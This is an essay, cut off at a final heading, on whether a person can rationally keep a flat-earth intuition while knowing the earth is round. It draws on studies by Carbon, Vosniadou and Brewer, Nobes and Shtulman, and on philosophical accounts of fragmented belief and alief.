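# Holding inconsistent beliefs for practical reasons: the flat-earth intuition and the knowledge that the earth is round

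## What does it mean to keep a belief one knows to be false?

Beliefs are inconsistent when they cannot all be true together. Philosophers usually consider it irrational to hold such beliefs knowingly, yet most people seem to live with some inconsistencies that they could state if asked. One example is the flat-earth intuition, the standing tendency to think, judge or act as if the earth's surface were flat, in someone who knows that it is not. Whether a person can rationally keep such an intuition is a question for epistemology, the study of knowledge and belief, though the answer depends partly on what psychologists find out about the intuition.

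A person with an ordinary education says without hesitation that the earth is round, and she can use this fact to explain time zones. Yet she pictures the ground as a plane that continues past the horizon. She thinks of "down" as the same direction everywhere, so Australians seem for a moment to hang from the underside of the globe. If someone asks her to find the shortest way from Berlin to Los Angeles on a Mercator wall map, she uses a ruler to draw a straight line over the English Channel, the Atlantic and New York.

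These errors are considerable. "Down" points towards the centre of the earth, so plumb lines in Berlin and Sydney differ in direction by about 145 degrees. An aircraft that followed the ruler line would fly roughly 10,700 kilometres, while the shortest route, which crosses Greenland, is about 9,300 kilometres. The shortest route lies along a great circle, a circle on the globe's surface whose centre is the centre of the earth.

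The psychologist Claus-Christian Carbon found people rather like her. In Carbon (2010), *The Earth is flat when personally significant experiences...*, no participant said the world was flat when asked outright, but some estimated distances between continents that were compatible with a flat earth. Carbon tested distances, not "down". He told Live Science, in *No, Really*, that "ninety-nine percent of all people" think the earth is round because they learned it in school. The percentage is surely a figure of speech, but few would dispute that most people believe it for that reason.

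Whether the flat-earth intuition conflicts with the knowledge that the earth is round depends on how the intuition is worded. "The ground is flat here" is compatible with "the earth is round", because a small enough patch of a large sphere is very nearly flat. The anthropologist Tim Ingold discusses an interview in which an experimenter presses a child, Darcy, about the shape of the earth. Darcy denies at one point that the earth is really round, then calls it round again, and explains that it looks flat under a house because the ground is flat. The experimenter took Darcy to be wilfully inconsistent. But apart from the one denial, Darcy's answers fit together well enough if "the ground" means the bit under the house and "the earth" means the whole planet. The intuition would conflict with the knowledge if it made a larger claim, such as that the surface between Berlin and Los Angeles is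 a plane.

### Four states that look alike

Knowing that the earth is round involves believing it, so anyone who knows this and still believes that the earth's surface is a plane seems to hold contradictory beliefs. This is odd because, as Lengbeyer (2025) notes in *Can Compartmentalization Make Sense of an Agent Holding Inconsistent Beliefs?*, it seems that nobody can believe something without regarding it as true, and yet people do appear to believe things they know to be false. Some of the oddity comes from confusing this state with others.

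Someone who believes both p and not-p has two beliefs, each of which can guide what she does. *Fragmented Models of Belief* (Egan, 2021) describes the usual pattern, in which the person acts as a believer in p would in some circumstances and as a believer in not-p would in others. Neither behaviour looks confused on its own. A traveller, for example, may treat the earth as round when she sets her watch and as flat when she rules a line on a map.

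Believing the single claim "p and not-p" would be much stranger than believing p and, separately, believing not-p. Egan points out that it is hard to say how someone with such a belief would behave, since it is unclear which actions would satisfy a person's desires if p and not-p were both true. The traveller does not believe that the earth is both flat and not flat, and would reject that claim at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) reports John Broome's suggestion that a belief of this form is irrational by itself. When the two beliefs are separate, whatever is wrong with how they fit together lies in the combination. So one can defend the flat-earth intuition without defending belief in contradictions.

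Someone who believes at nine o'clock that the earth is flat, and at ten that it is round, has changed her mind and may never have held both beliefs at once. Such wavering can be hard to distinguish from holding inconsistent beliefs. In *Do Whales Have Hair?*, the psychologists Sommer and Lombrozo propose three conditions for saying that a person holds inconsistent beliefs at one time. She must give the conflicting answers without a chance to learn anything in between, the answers must express beliefs and not guesses, and she must acknowledge the conflict. The last condition rules out cases where she merely understood a question in two ways. For example, people may agree that all ducks lay eggs but deny that male ducks do, because they first took "all ducks" to mean all species of duck. Sommer and Lombrozo then asked 500 people sets of related questions, such as whether whales have hair, whether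 whales are mammals and whether all mammals have hair. When the order of the questions kept the relevant knowledge out of mind, 20.5 per cent gave inconsistent answers, against 8 per cent when the questions about that knowledge came first. Those who had been inconsistent were much more likely to want to change an answer once they saw all three together.

The flat-earth case easily meets two of these conditions. The traveller learns nothing between the question about the earth's shape and the request for a route, and she will readily admit the conflict. The case may not meet the condition about guesses, because someone who has never thought about how far Cape Town is from Tokyo may have no belief about the distance and may only produce a number when asked. The case also differs from the whale example, because a person who sees that whales must have hair can correct the answer for good, while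 the traveller may use the ruler again next week.

A person can have a belief without using it at that moment, so the traveller can have both beliefs even if the two are never used at the same instant. Lengbeyer suggests that some apparent cases of simultaneous inconsistency are really rapid shifts that the person does not notice as her purposes change. Even so, at any given moment the traveller is disposed to say "round" in response to one request and to draw a straight line in response to another, and these standing dispositions are why we might describe the traveller as having two beliefs.

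A person can have an impression that she does not believe. Two lines of equal length may still look unequal after she has measured them, and nobody would call her inconsistent. If the flat-earth intuition is like that, she has only one belief about the shape of the earth, along with an impression that persists despite it. But she acts on the intuition, at least when she is not paying attention, whereas someone who has measured the lines will usually act on the measurement. Part of the dispute is about the word "belief". Bendaña and Mandelbaum (2021), in *The Fragmentation of Belief*, call the stored states that interest them beliefs, but invite readers who reserve that word for states a person endorses on reflection to substitute "information". This substitution would not change the psychology, but it would affect the verdict on rationality, because philosophers who require consistency require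 it of beliefs.

### Evidence, fit and usefulness

The consistency requirement is the claim that it must be possible for all of a rational person's beliefs to be true together. It is appealing because a believer who notices an inconsistency knows, without looking at any further evidence, that at least one of the beliefs is false. Some philosophers limit the requirement to inconsistencies that the believer recognises, since some inconsistencies may take a long proof to uncover. Even this limited version faces hard cases, such as the preface paradox, in which an author believes every claim in a book and also believes that the book contains a mistake. The flat-earth inconsistency, at least, is obvious enough that a child can state it.

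Judging whether beliefs are consistent with each other is different from judging one belief by the evidence for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Ravi, who believes that all taxes are illegitimate and also that income taxes are legitimate. A left-liberal and an anarcho-capitalist will disagree about which belief Ravi should drop, and someone with no political views may have no opinion, but all of them can see that the two beliefs are inconsistent. Philosophers call this a judgement of structural rationality. Whether Ravi has good grounds for either belief is a question of substantive rationality, and answering it requires some knowledge of taxes.

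A person's beliefs about the earth's shape can be consistent without being well supported by evidence. Sullivan-Bissett (2025), in *Irrationality*, describes a man called Jack who believes that NASA and the world's governments are covering up the fact that the earth is flat. Jack's beliefs about the earth may be consistent, but they are faulty because they rest on poor testimony and he keeps them despite overwhelming evidence. The traveller could make her own beliefs consistent by agreeing with Jack that the earth is flat, but that would not be an improvement. Consistency requires only that she give up one of her conflicting beliefs, and she needs the evidence to decide which one.

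Both judgements belong to epistemic rationality, which means believing what one's evidence supports, with truth as the aim. Practical rationality means acting, or being disposed, in the way that best serves one's ends. The two can diverge, because a habit of thinking may serve someone well even though the thought is false. Philosophers have long disputed whether this benefit could ever be a reason to believe. Evidentialists hold that only evidence can be a reason for belief, while pragmatists hold that usefulness can be one too.

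### What "for practical reasons" can mean

People who say that they keep the flat-earth intuition for practical reasons could mean any of four things, which support quite different conclusions.

People who say they keep a belief they know to be false may mean that the intuition is quick and good enough. Over a kilometre of level ground, the earth's surface falls about eight centimetres away from a true plane, and a person walking to the station loses nothing by ignoring that. Lengbeyer calls this a "simplified idea", a more elementary version of something the person also represents more fully, which can be more useful than the full version in its proper setting. Leaving the two beliefs unreconciled also saves effort. Johnston (2022), in *Contradictions and the structure of reasoning*, holds that a thinker usually does better to reason from beliefs that conflict in places than to make all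 of them agree. It is less clear how much this justifies. An earlier paper by Egan, *Seeing and believing*, describes the tempting thought that only limited mental resources excuse people for having divided beliefs, so a mind with more capacity would have no such excuse. The flat picture's convenience on a walk to the station also doesn't justify relying on the ruler line to Los Angeles.

They may mean instead that the intuition cannot be removed. *Encapsulated Failures* (Jenkin, 2025) discusses beliefs that don't respond to what a person knows because of encapsulation, the degree to which one part of the mind cannot use information stored in another. Someone may know that a friend is frowning because of a headache and still, after a glance, automatically believe that the friend is angry. If the flat-earth intuition works this way, it seems unfair to demand that the traveller give it up,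 on the principle that "ought" implies "can". This excuses the traveller but doesn't show that the intuition is worth having, since the same excuse would apply to a useless one.

A stronger claim is that one cannot act or deliberate without the belief. Kant defended belief in God and the immortality of the soul on something like this ground, as "postulates" that moral action needs. The claim is hard to defend for the flat earth at large scales, since navigators plan routes along great circles every day. It is more plausible at small scales, because it is not easy to imagine pouring a glass of water without taking "down" to be a fixed direction, at least across the table.

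Some people keep a belief because it is comforting. Sullivan-Bissett's example is Katie, who believes that her wife is faithful despite strong evidence of an affair. Pascal's Wager, which Kelly cites as perhaps the best-known attempt to base belief on its expected consequences, is similar in that Pascal recommended belief in God for what the believer stands to gain by believing. The flat picture, by contrast, is useful because it guides someone to the station.

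The puzzle about the flat earth concerns speed, permanence and indispensability, unlike cases where people keep a belief for comfort. Picturing the ground as flat makes nobody feel better, and the traveller has no motive to avoid looking at a globe, the way Katie has to avoid looking at her wife's phone.

### The puzzle

Each of the following claims about the traveller is plausible.

1. She believes that the earth's surface is a plane, and she believes that it is not.
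2. A rational person's beliefs must be capable of all being true together.
3. She is not irrational.

These claims cannot all be true if "rational" has the same sense throughout. If the last claim means only that her habits serve her well, it concerns practical rationality, and there is no problem to solve. The problem arises when it also means that she is not at fault as a believer.

A philosopher who follows Tamar Gendler could say that a person who knows the earth is round doesn't also believe it is flat, because her flat-earth intuition is an alief, an automatic, habitual state that can conflict with what she believes. Clayton Littlejohn holds that inconsistent beliefs can be rational even when the thinker knows they are inconsistent. Smith, in *Is it ever rational to hold inconsistent beliefs?*, agrees for at least one kind of case but keeps consistency as a condition on justified belief.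 On Jenkin's view, the person could still be called irrational, because a belief that doesn't respond to her reasons due to encapsulation is irrational, though less so than one that doesn't respond to them due to laziness or pride.

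## Does learning that the earth is round remove the flat-earth intuition?

The traveller with the ruler is invented, and the puzzle about her would matter little if nobody who knew that the earth is round still treated it as flat. Asking people directly doesn't settle whether they do. When Carbon asked 120 undergraduates, none said they believed in a flat world, but they could have been repeating what they learned at school. So Carbon also asked people for the distances between cities, and worked out what shape of earth their answers implied.

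### The shape implied by people's distances

Distances can reveal a surface's shape because some sets of distances are impossible on a flat surface. The North Pole is about 10,000 kilometres from each of three points on the equator, at longitudes 0, 90 and 180 degrees. The middle point is also about 10,000 kilometres from each of the outer two, which are about 20,000 kilometres apart. Nobody can mark all four places to scale on a flat sheet, because the only spot 10,000 kilometres from both outer points is halfway between them. The pole and the middle point would both have to be there, although they are 10,000 kilometres apart.

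Carbon's participants were 44 adults aged 19 to 71, with no special training in geography or astronomy. Each estimated the 15 distances between Berlin, Cape Town, Los Angeles, Rio de Janeiro, Sydney and Tokyo. Carbon then compared the estimates with imaginary globes with radii from 4,800 to 10,000 kilometres, in steps of 10. For each globe, he treated an estimate as a distance d over the surface and calculated the length of a straight tunnel between the same two cities. On a globe of radius R, that length is 2R sin(d/2R), with the angle in radians. A computer program placed the six cities on the globe so that the tunnels between them came as close as possible to the calculated lengths, and measured the remaining mismatch. The radius with the least mismatch is the size of globe that the estimates imply. When Carbon used the true distances, the fit was perfect at 6,371 kilometres, the earth's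 mean radius.

He also asked the participants whether they had ever personally experienced the earth as a sphere. The estimates of the 16 who said yes best fit a globe with a radius of 5,860 kilometres, only 8 per cent too small. For the 16 who said no, the fit kept improving as the radius increased, so there was no best radius. A larger globe has a flatter surface, and one of infinite radius would be a plane, so Carbon concluded that these people's estimates were compatible with a flat earth.

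Carbon's result is compatible with a flat earth but doesn't establish that people imagined one, because the largest globe he tried was only about one and a half times as wide as the real earth. People who imagined a much larger globe could have produced the same result, and there is some sign that they did. On average, the group without the experience put the earth's diameter at 21,831 kilometres, when the true figure is 12,756. That implies a radius of about 10,900 kilometres, just beyond the range Carbon tested. But the same people's answers about the longest possible distance between two points on the earth imply a radius nearer 8,600 kilometres, and a globe of that size should have shown up as a best fit. An oversized globe is therefore a possible explanation of the result, though not obviously a better one than a flat earth.

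The comparison has other weaknesses. Twelve of the 44 participants left the question about experience blank, so Carbon dropped them from the comparison, which left two small groups. He gives no margin of error for the radius. He also relied on participants' own accounts of their experience. One recalled seeing a curved horizon at sea, while another thought only an astronaut could have the experience. The curve of the horizon is very hard to see from a beach, so people who already picture the earth as a ball may be readier to think they have seen it. In that case the round picture would have led to the reported experience, rather than the other way round. Sex may also have played a part, since 15 of the 16 people without the experience were women. The article gives both 10 and 6 as the number of women in the other group, and the reported p-value fits 10.

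The study also doesn't show where a flat picture would have come from. Some participants may have remembered a wall map. Carbon doubts this because, in work by Battersby and Montello, people's estimates of the areas of countries did not reproduce the distortions of the Mercator map. But that work concerned areas, and people may still use a remembered map to estimate distances.

Even so, the result counts against the view that learning the fact is enough to remove the intuition. The two groups did not differ reliably in geographical knowledge or travel, and the people without the experience had, if anything, taken more flights (21 on average, against 13). All of them knew that the earth is round, yet half of those Carbon compared gave distances that no globe in his range fitted best. The other half gave distances that fit a globe of nearly the right size. If the flat-earth intuition survives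 learning, it does not seem to survive in everybody, at least not in a form that affects estimates of distance.

### Did children ever think the earth was flat?

If the flat-earth intuition survives learning, children who have not yet learned that the earth is round should have it too. In *Mental models of the earth*, Vosniadou and Brewer (1992) asked children to draw the earth and to say where people live, what is below the earth and where someone would end up after walking in a straight line for many days. They concluded that children start from a flat earth, because the ground looks flat and things without support fall down. When adults tell them that the earth is round, children try to fit this into the picture they already have. Some imagine a hollow ball with people living inside it, and others a ball with a flattened top. Some imagine what Vosniadou and Brewer called a "dual earth",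 with a flat earth where people live and a separate round one in the sky. The researchers classed a child's model as "mixed" if the answers fitted no single picture. According to Carbon, about two thirds of the first graders had a dual or a mixed model.

Vosniadou and Brewer held that children understand that the earth is a sphere only after they have reinterpreted the assumptions that led them to think it was flat. If they are right, an adult who fully understood that the earth is round would have no flat-earth intuition left to suppress.

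The interviews may have created some of the confusion that the researchers found. Darcy, the child whose interview Ingold discusses, first drew a round earth. When the experimenter asked where people live, Darcy drew a house along the bottom edge of the paper, away from the earth, and when asked again she drew another. At the third request she erased one house and drew a stick figure on the round earth. The experimenter then asked why the earth was flat under the remaining house. Ingold blames the confusion that followed on the experimenter, who was using "earth" to mean the ground.

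The psychologist Gavin Nobes has made a similar complaint about the method in general. To test it, Nobes, Frède and Panagiotaki (2022), in *Astronomers' representations of the earth and day / night cycle*, gave the children's questions to 44 astronomers at the Paris and Toulouse observatories. By the original scoring, more than 40 per cent of the astronomers' answers about the earth were unscientific. When asked where people live, they chose "only on the top of the earth" 29 times and "all around the earth" 17 times, with some choosing both. Twenty-four described the earth as an oval like a flattened ball, which is correct but was scored as a mistake. Even when each person's most scientific answers were used, only 18 of 42 astronomers were classed as having a scientific model of the earth, and the rest as mixed. One astronomer warned that anybody who used the questionnaire would "deduce completely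 erroneous ideas about children's answers".

The astronomers' results are strong evidence against the "mixed" category, since people who understand the earth well can be placed in it. They are weaker evidence against the other categories, because no astronomer was classified as believing in a flat, hollow or dual earth. Ordinary adults came closer to being classified that way. In *Adults' representations of the earth*, an earlier study by Nobes and Panagiotaki, 15 per cent of the adults' drawings were identical to children's "naive" ones, and the adults explained in interviews that they found the task confusing.

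Clearer questions also make children look better informed. In one experiment, Panagiotaki and colleagues gave the original questions to some six- and seven-year-olds and asked others to imagine looking at the earth from a spaceship. On four comparable items, the children averaged 1.93 scientific answers with the original wording and 3.25 with the new wording. The astronomers averaged 2.48 with the original wording. Children also do well when they can choose an answer instead of drawing one. Cognition and Culture's *Who thinks the Earth is flat?* describes an experiment in which children as young as five ranked pictures of the earth, preferred the sphere and hardly ever chose a disc. In *Children's understanding of the earth in a multicultural community*, Nobes, Moore and colleagues (2003) examined how children's answers combined and found no sign of coherent models. The combinations were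 scattered, as one would expect if the children had separate pieces of knowledge.

Nobes and colleagues infer from these results that intuitions of flatness are very weak or do not exist. Their evidence does not fully support this. Choosing the right picture shows that a child knows the earth is round, but Carbon's adults knew that too, and a picture test cannot detect an intuition that appears only when people are thinking about something else. The spaceship wording may also help children choose correctly by reminding them of photographs of the globe.

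The evidence weakens the idea that the adult intuition is left over from childhood. If children have no view of the earth's shape until adults give them one, the traveller with her ruler is not falling back on something she believed at the age of four. She may be forming the flat picture anew from level ground and printed maps. The idea of a leftover belief fits better in some places. Nobes and colleagues mention that children in Burkina Faso hear from storytellers and elders that the earth is flat and then learn otherwise at school, and that this conflict can slow their acceptance of the scientific account.

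### Slow answers to counterintuitive questions

In other parts of science there is less doubt that children start with mistaken ideas. Young children often say that the sun is alive and trees are not, for example, because they associate life with movement. In *Ghosts of Theories Past*, Shtulman and Valcarcel (2011) tested whether ideas like these leave traces in educated adults. They asked 65 American undergraduates to judge 200 statements true or false as quickly as they could without sacrificing accuracy. The statements covered ten subjects, from fractions to evolution, and came in sets of four. In one astronomy set, intuition correctly suggests that the moon revolves around the earth and that the sun does not revolve around the moon, but wrongly suggests that the sun revolves around the earth and that the earth does not revolve around the sun. Since all four statements have the same form,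 any difference in difficulty should come mainly from the conflict between intuition and science.

The students did worse on the counterintuitive statements in all ten subjects. In astronomy they got 66 per cent of them right, compared with 83 per cent of the intuitive ones. They were also slower, averaging 3.77 seconds on a counterintuitive statement and 3.32 on an intuitive one. Shtulman and Valcarcel published a larger version of the study in 2012, with 150 students. According to Scientific American's *Your Scientific Reasoning Is More Flawed Than You Think*, the delay was again almost half a second. Shtulman and Harrington (2016) report in *Tensions Between Science and Intuition Across the Lifespan* that the larger study found conflict between science and intuition for 86 per cent of the 50 concepts tested.

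Age does not seem to remove the delay. Shtulman and Harrington gave the same task to 104 students and 48 adults with an average age of 65. The delay was 0.36 seconds for the students and 0.69 seconds for the older group. The longer delay doesn't necessarily mean that intuitions strengthen with age, because the older people were slower at everything. The groups' delays also differed reliably in only four of the ten subjects, and astronomy was not among those four. The older group included some professors, whose results allow a rough comparison by expertise.

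| Older adults | Number | Accuracy lost on counterintuitive statements | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not professors | 27 | 20 percentage points | 0.72 s |
| Humanities professors | 11 | 13 percentage points | 0.82 s |
| Science professors | 10 | 9 percentage points | 0.46 s |

The science professors made fewer mistakes and had the shortest delay, although the difference in delay was not statistically significant. The study included only ten professors, so it could easily have missed a real benefit of expertise. It does show that a career in science had not eliminated their delay. Goldberg and Thompson-Schill similarly reported that biology professors were slower to classify plants than animals as living things, though the professors had less trouble than undergraduates did.

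These scientists may not have been experts in what the tests covered, since a biologist who studies reactions inside cells rarely needs to consider whether plants are alive. Shtulman and Young (2024), in *Tempering the tension between science and intuition*, therefore tried to change the delay directly. In their first experiment, 100 students judged statements about life and matter. Between statements, some saw scientific images such as force diagrams, some saw photographs of everyday objects such as dumbbells, and some saw only a cross. The scientific images made the students somewhat more accurate but no faster.

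In the second experiment, 138 students took a seven-minute tutorial on either life or matter, which explained the science and corrected common misconceptions. Their accuracy on counterintuitive statements in the subject they had studied rose from 81 to 92 per cent. The delay shrank slightly, from 138 to 101 milliseconds, but it shrank just as much in the subject they had not studied, so the cause was probably practice with the task. Young and Shtulman (2020), in *How Children's Cognitive Reflection Shapes Their Science Understanding*, gave schoolchildren similar lessons, and the children also became more accurate but not quicker. A few minutes of teaching is a weak test of what years of practice could do.

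None of this research measured the flat-earth intuition. Shtulman and Harrington list their astronomy concepts as planet, star, solar system, lunar phase and season, and the later experiments dealt only with life and matter. The argument that the flat-earth intuition survives relies on an analogy with these other concepts.

### What a delay can show

Shtulman and Valcarcel take the delay as evidence that scientific knowledge suppresses an earlier theory without replacing it. But people may also be slower because they have learned the counterintuitive facts less well. Scientific American reports the reply that the students with the best overall scores were especially slow on the counterintuitive statements, when better learning should have made them faster. This does not prove much, because careful people tend to be both slower and more accurate. In a later experiment with 134 students, described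 in *Competing Explanations of Competing Explanations*, Shtulman and Legare (2020) found that those who had taken more science and mathematics courses were quicker with counterintuitive statements, which fits the explanation that weaker learning causes the delay. A stronger reply is that the delay remains when researchers count only correct answers, and that it persists in professors.

Shtulman and Legare tested whether the delay reflects only habits of speech. "Tiger" and "alive" occur together more often than "mushroom" and "alive", which might be enough to make one sentence easier than the other. They counted how often such words appeared together in a large database of publications. They also had students rate how closely each item resembled a typical case, for instance whether it moves by itself and has goals. The ratings explained 26 per cent of the variation in speed between statements,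 and the word counts explained 5 per cent. Shtulman and Legare acknowledge that the comparison was slightly uneven, because the ratings came from the same students who did the task and the word counts came from other people's publications. Still, the delay seems to be related to how people think about the things, and not only to the words.

That does not show that an old theory has survived. People are also quicker to agree that a robin is a bird than that a penguin is, because a penguin is a less typical bird, not because they are suppressing an earlier theory that penguins are not birds. Petunias may likewise be less typical living things. This explanation works less well for the statement that the earth revolves around the sun, because judging it does not involve putting an item in a category.

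People can also hesitate over a question because it has two reasonable answers. "Air has weight" is true in physics, but in ordinary speech a thing has weight if you can feel it in your hand. Shtulman and Legare reply that scientists and people just trained in the scientific meaning also show the delay. But scientists still use the ordinary meaning at home, and expertise can make a question more ambiguous. One astronomer in Nobes's study thought it equally correct to say that night falls because the sun has gone round the earth or because the earth has turned, depending on one's point of view.

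Even if the delay comes from competition between two answers, a person need not believe both. In the Stroop task, people name the ink colour of a printed word, and they are slower when the word "red" appears in green ink. Reading the word brings the wrong answer to mind and they have to hold it back, but they never believe that the ink is red. A student who hesitates over whether the earth revolves around the sun might be in the same position. Her delay is evidence that something is pulling her towards the other answer, which could be a belief, a habit or the memory of the word "sunrise".

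Shtulman and Young cite brain-imaging studies in which people who correctly answered counterintuitive questions showed more activity in regions that researchers associate with noticing errors and holding back responses. The Stroop task engages some of the same regions, so the scans support the idea of competition but don't show what is competing.

### Suppressed, removed or made again

Zaitchik and Solomon found evidence for suppression that does not depend on small differences in speed. They asked people with Alzheimer's disease what it means for something to be alive, and gave them as long as they liked to answer. The patients tended to mention movement, rarely named plants as examples of living things, and judged the sun and the wind to be alive. Healthy people of the same age did not answer this way. The natural reading is that the patients had kept the childhood idea all along and the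 disease weakened whatever suppressed it. But the patients may instead have lost the scientific idea and worked out a new answer from appearances, much as a child does.

Cognition and Culture's *How persistent are intuitive (erroneous) beliefs?* describes another kind of evidence, from memory. People watched a moving object vanish and then had to recall where it had been. They typically remembered it as further along than it was, on a path that fits the old idea of impetus (a force inside a moving object that gradually runs out) better than it fits Newton's physics. They were not asked about physics, so ambiguous wording cannot explain the mistake.

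It may make little difference to the traveller whether the flat picture was stored all along or she makes it again each time she looks at a map, since learning that the earth is round has not stopped it from coming back. The difference matters more to someone who wants to get rid of the picture. A stored idea might fade with disuse, but a picture that level ground and flat maps keep producing would return for as long as she lived among them. Carbon compared people who already differed, so his comparison cannot show which explanation is right. Researchers could test this by asking the same people to estimate distances before and after some weeks of working with a globe, and again a year later.

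Suppression is an odd description of what the traveller does. Students who hesitate over the earth and the sun usually answer correctly, and researchers measure the delay on correct answers. The traveller draws a straight line from Berlin to Los Angeles without hesitating, and she may not think of the earth's shape at all unless somebody mentions the globe.

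## Is the flat-earth intuition really a belief?

The intuition that leads the traveller to rule a straight line from Berlin to Los Angeles may not be a belief that the earth's surface is flat. If it isn't, her only belief about the earth's shape is the true one, and she isn't being inconsistent. Philosophers disagree about what else the intuition could be, mostly because they disagree about what makes any mental state a belief. *Belief*, an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, groups the usual conditions by what causes a belief, what actions it causes and how it interacts with other mental states. For example, the belief that it is raining typically comes from evidence of rain. It makes someone who wants to stay dry take an umbrella, and it combines with her other beliefs, so that she also concludes that the washing is getting wet. The flat-earth intuition fits this pattern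 only in part. It affects how the traveller draws her route, as a belief would, but it has persisted despite years of evidence that the earth is round.

### An appearance

Perhaps the earth merely looks flat to us, and we don't believe that it is. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines with arrowheads pointing in opposite directions look unequal, even to someone who has measured them. Helton (2015) observes in *Two Worlds, One Mind* that even people who study perception and have seen the figure countless times still see lines of different lengths. Her other example is a short film by Heider and Simmel in which simple moving shapes seem to act on intentions, although viewers know that shapes have none.

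A mere appearance persists after a person learns the truth, but it does not decide what she concludes. A field still looks flat to someone who knows the earth is round, but this isn't much of an illusion, because a field really is nearly flat. The traveller goes wrong when she extends that flatness across the Atlantic, which she has never seen from shore to shore. She is looking at a map, which really is flat. So the look of the ground may explain why a flat picture comes naturally to her, but not why she applies it to a route she cannot see.

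An "appearance" can also be an intuition, something that seems true when one thinks about it. In *Just Another Article on Moore's Paradox, but We Don't Believe That*, Fileva and Brakel give the example of someone who says that quantum entanglement is real but intuits that it is not. Her beliefs do not conflict. The same is surely true of someone who pictures Australians hanging from the underside of the globe and then laughs at the idea. It is less clear that someone who uses that picture to plan a route has no conflicting beliefs.

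In *Believing in Perceiving*, Jake Quilty-Dunn argues that people may believe what an illusion shows them even when they know it is an illusion. He discusses a photograph of an Ames room, a distorted room that disguises how far away people are standing. A woman on the right looks nearly twice as tall as a man on the left, who is really just farther from the camera. Viewers who know the trick believe that the woman is not so tall, but on Quilty-Dunn's view they may also believe that she is. He argues that perceiving something automatically produces a belief, because a mind that checked everything it saw against everything it already believed would be too slow to escape a predator such as a tiger. If this process doesn't take into account what viewers already believe, learning about the trick will not stop it. They deny that the woman is taller because they don't endorse the belief, meaning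 that they don't attribute it to themselves and are unwilling to assert or defend it.

Quilty-Dunn argues that a person can believe something without asserting it or acting on it, because a belief is a disposition to do such things, and other states can block a disposition without removing it. A man who wants a beer and believes there is one in the refrigerator may stay at his desk because he has a paper to finish, but he still believes the beer is there. Likewise, Quilty-Dunn holds, the belief that the woman is taller would guide the viewer's speech and actions if her contrary belief did not block it.

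This is hard to check. If the viewer forgot about the trick, she would no doubt act as though the woman were taller, but she might have formed that belief only then, rather than holding it all along. Quilty-Dunn suggests timing people as they reject a sentence that describes what an illusion shows. He expects a delay if they have a belief to overcome, but the Stroop task produces a delay even though nobody has such a belief. He also aims only to show that known illusions do not refute Thomas Reid's old theory that perceiving includes believing. And if he is right, the person in the field gains only the belief that the ground in front of her is flat, which is close to the truth, so the line across the Atlantic still needs another explanation.

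### A habit that the map sets off

Tamar Gendler's notion of alief offers an alternative to calling the intuition a belief. *Alief and Belief* (Gendler 2007) begins with the Grand Canyon Skywalk, a glass horseshoe that extends 70 feet from the canyon's rim, about 4,000 feet above the floor. A newspaper reporter saw one visitor clutch the glass side and a guard's arm, afraid to move to the transparent middle. Gendler thinks that visitors who do walk to the middle believe the walkway is safe, because nobody would willingly step over such a drop with any doubt about it. Yet they also shudder. According to Gendler, the sight of the drop has triggered an alief, which combines a representation of danger, a feeling of fear and a readiness to retreat. Past experience, the person's own or her ancestors', has linked the three by association, so something in her surroundings can trigger them all together.

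Gendler considers whether the visitors might instead be deceiving someone, deceiving themselves, in doubt or forgetful, and rejects each explanation. She argues against forgetfulness with an example from a trip to Baltimore, when she had left her wallet at home. She borrowed cash from a friend, and while explaining that she needed it because she didn't have her wallet, she began to search her bag for the wallet to put the money in.

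The wallet case is a better model for the traveller than the Skywalk case, since neither searching for a wallet nor drawing a line with a ruler involves much feeling. In a companion paper, *Alief in Action (and Reaction)* (2008), Gendler describes an alief as roughly a tendency, inborn or learned by habit, to react in a set way to what something appears to be. Joining two dots on a map with a straight line is a habit of this kind. People practise it on city maps, where it works, and a world atlas triggers it too. This would explain why the traveller does not hesitate, and why she might never draw the line if she were using a globe.

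A person will normally revise a belief when she learns that it is false, but an alief can continue unchanged after she learns the facts, because it never depended on her taking anything to be true. This difference is the test for an alief. Gendler's evidence is an experiment by Paul Rozin and colleagues, who poured sugar into two bottles while the participants watched. The participants then labelled one bottle as table sugar and the other as "not sodium cyanide, not poison", and were reluctant to taste a drink sweetened from the second. They did not believe that the bottle contained cyanide, and the label denied it, so the reluctance presumably came from the word alone.

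Gendler contrasts aliefs with what the philosopher H. H. Price called half-beliefs, which people drop when the stakes are high enough. Price described a man who avoids walking under ladders but goes straight under one when he is about to miss a train. Gendler says that she would still shudder on a glass bridge if she were crossing it to rescue her child. The traveller seems closer to Price's man in this respect. If she were paying for the aircraft's fuel, she would probably look up the route, and she would feel no lingering pull towards New York.

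The main objection to alief comes from Eric Mandelbaum's *Against Alief* (2013), which asks whether the content of an alief is a claim that can be true or false, or only a string of associated ideas. If it is a claim, he argues, an alief is hard to tell from a belief, since the belief that there is a tiger in one's bed also comes with fear and a readiness to run. If it is only a string of ideas, it explains too little. Rozin and colleagues had earlier used a label that simply read "sodium cyanide", and people avoided that bottle too. Associating the ideas of cyanide, danger and avoidance would not explain why they avoided the bottle and not, for example, the window. They must have represented the bottle as containing cyanide, which is a claim that can be true or false.

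Mandelbaum adds that these states enter into reasoning. People will pay extra for clothing that a celebrity they admire has worn, but the premium is much smaller if the clothing has since been washed. He infers that they unconsciously take it to contain something of the celebrity and reason that washing removes this. The example is weaker evidence than the bottle, because a fan may simply have an ordinary desire for an object with real traces of its owner. That explanation would fit *Resisting Aliefs* (Kwong 2012), which argues that ordinary beliefs and desires fully explain many of Gendler's cases.

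The objection has some force against an alief account of the traveller. After drawing her line, she concludes that the flight will pass over New York and stay well south of the Arctic, and she may leave her warmest coat at home. Habit could explain how she draws the line, but these further conclusions follow from a claim about a particular route. Perhaps she draws the line out of habit and then forms an ordinary belief about the route. Albahari (2014) defends a compromise of this general kind, on which alief is real but explains less than Gendler thinks, and each case must be judged separately.

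Fileva and Brakel judge whether someone holds a belief by what the person does. They compare a filmgoer, who is afraid of a slime monster but has no impulse to leave his seat, with a man called Luke, who accepts that the Skywalk is safe but still can't bring himself to cross it. They argue that Luke's refusal shows that the way things seem to him has produced a belief that the walkway is unsafe, or at least a doubt. But Gendler searched her bag without believing that her wallet was in it, so action alone can't show what someone believes. The effect of a reminder may be more telling. Gendler would have stopped searching as soon as she took in her own words. The traveller can agree partway through her line that the earth is round and still finish it, because she doesn't see what the earth's shape has to do with it.

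### Flat enough here

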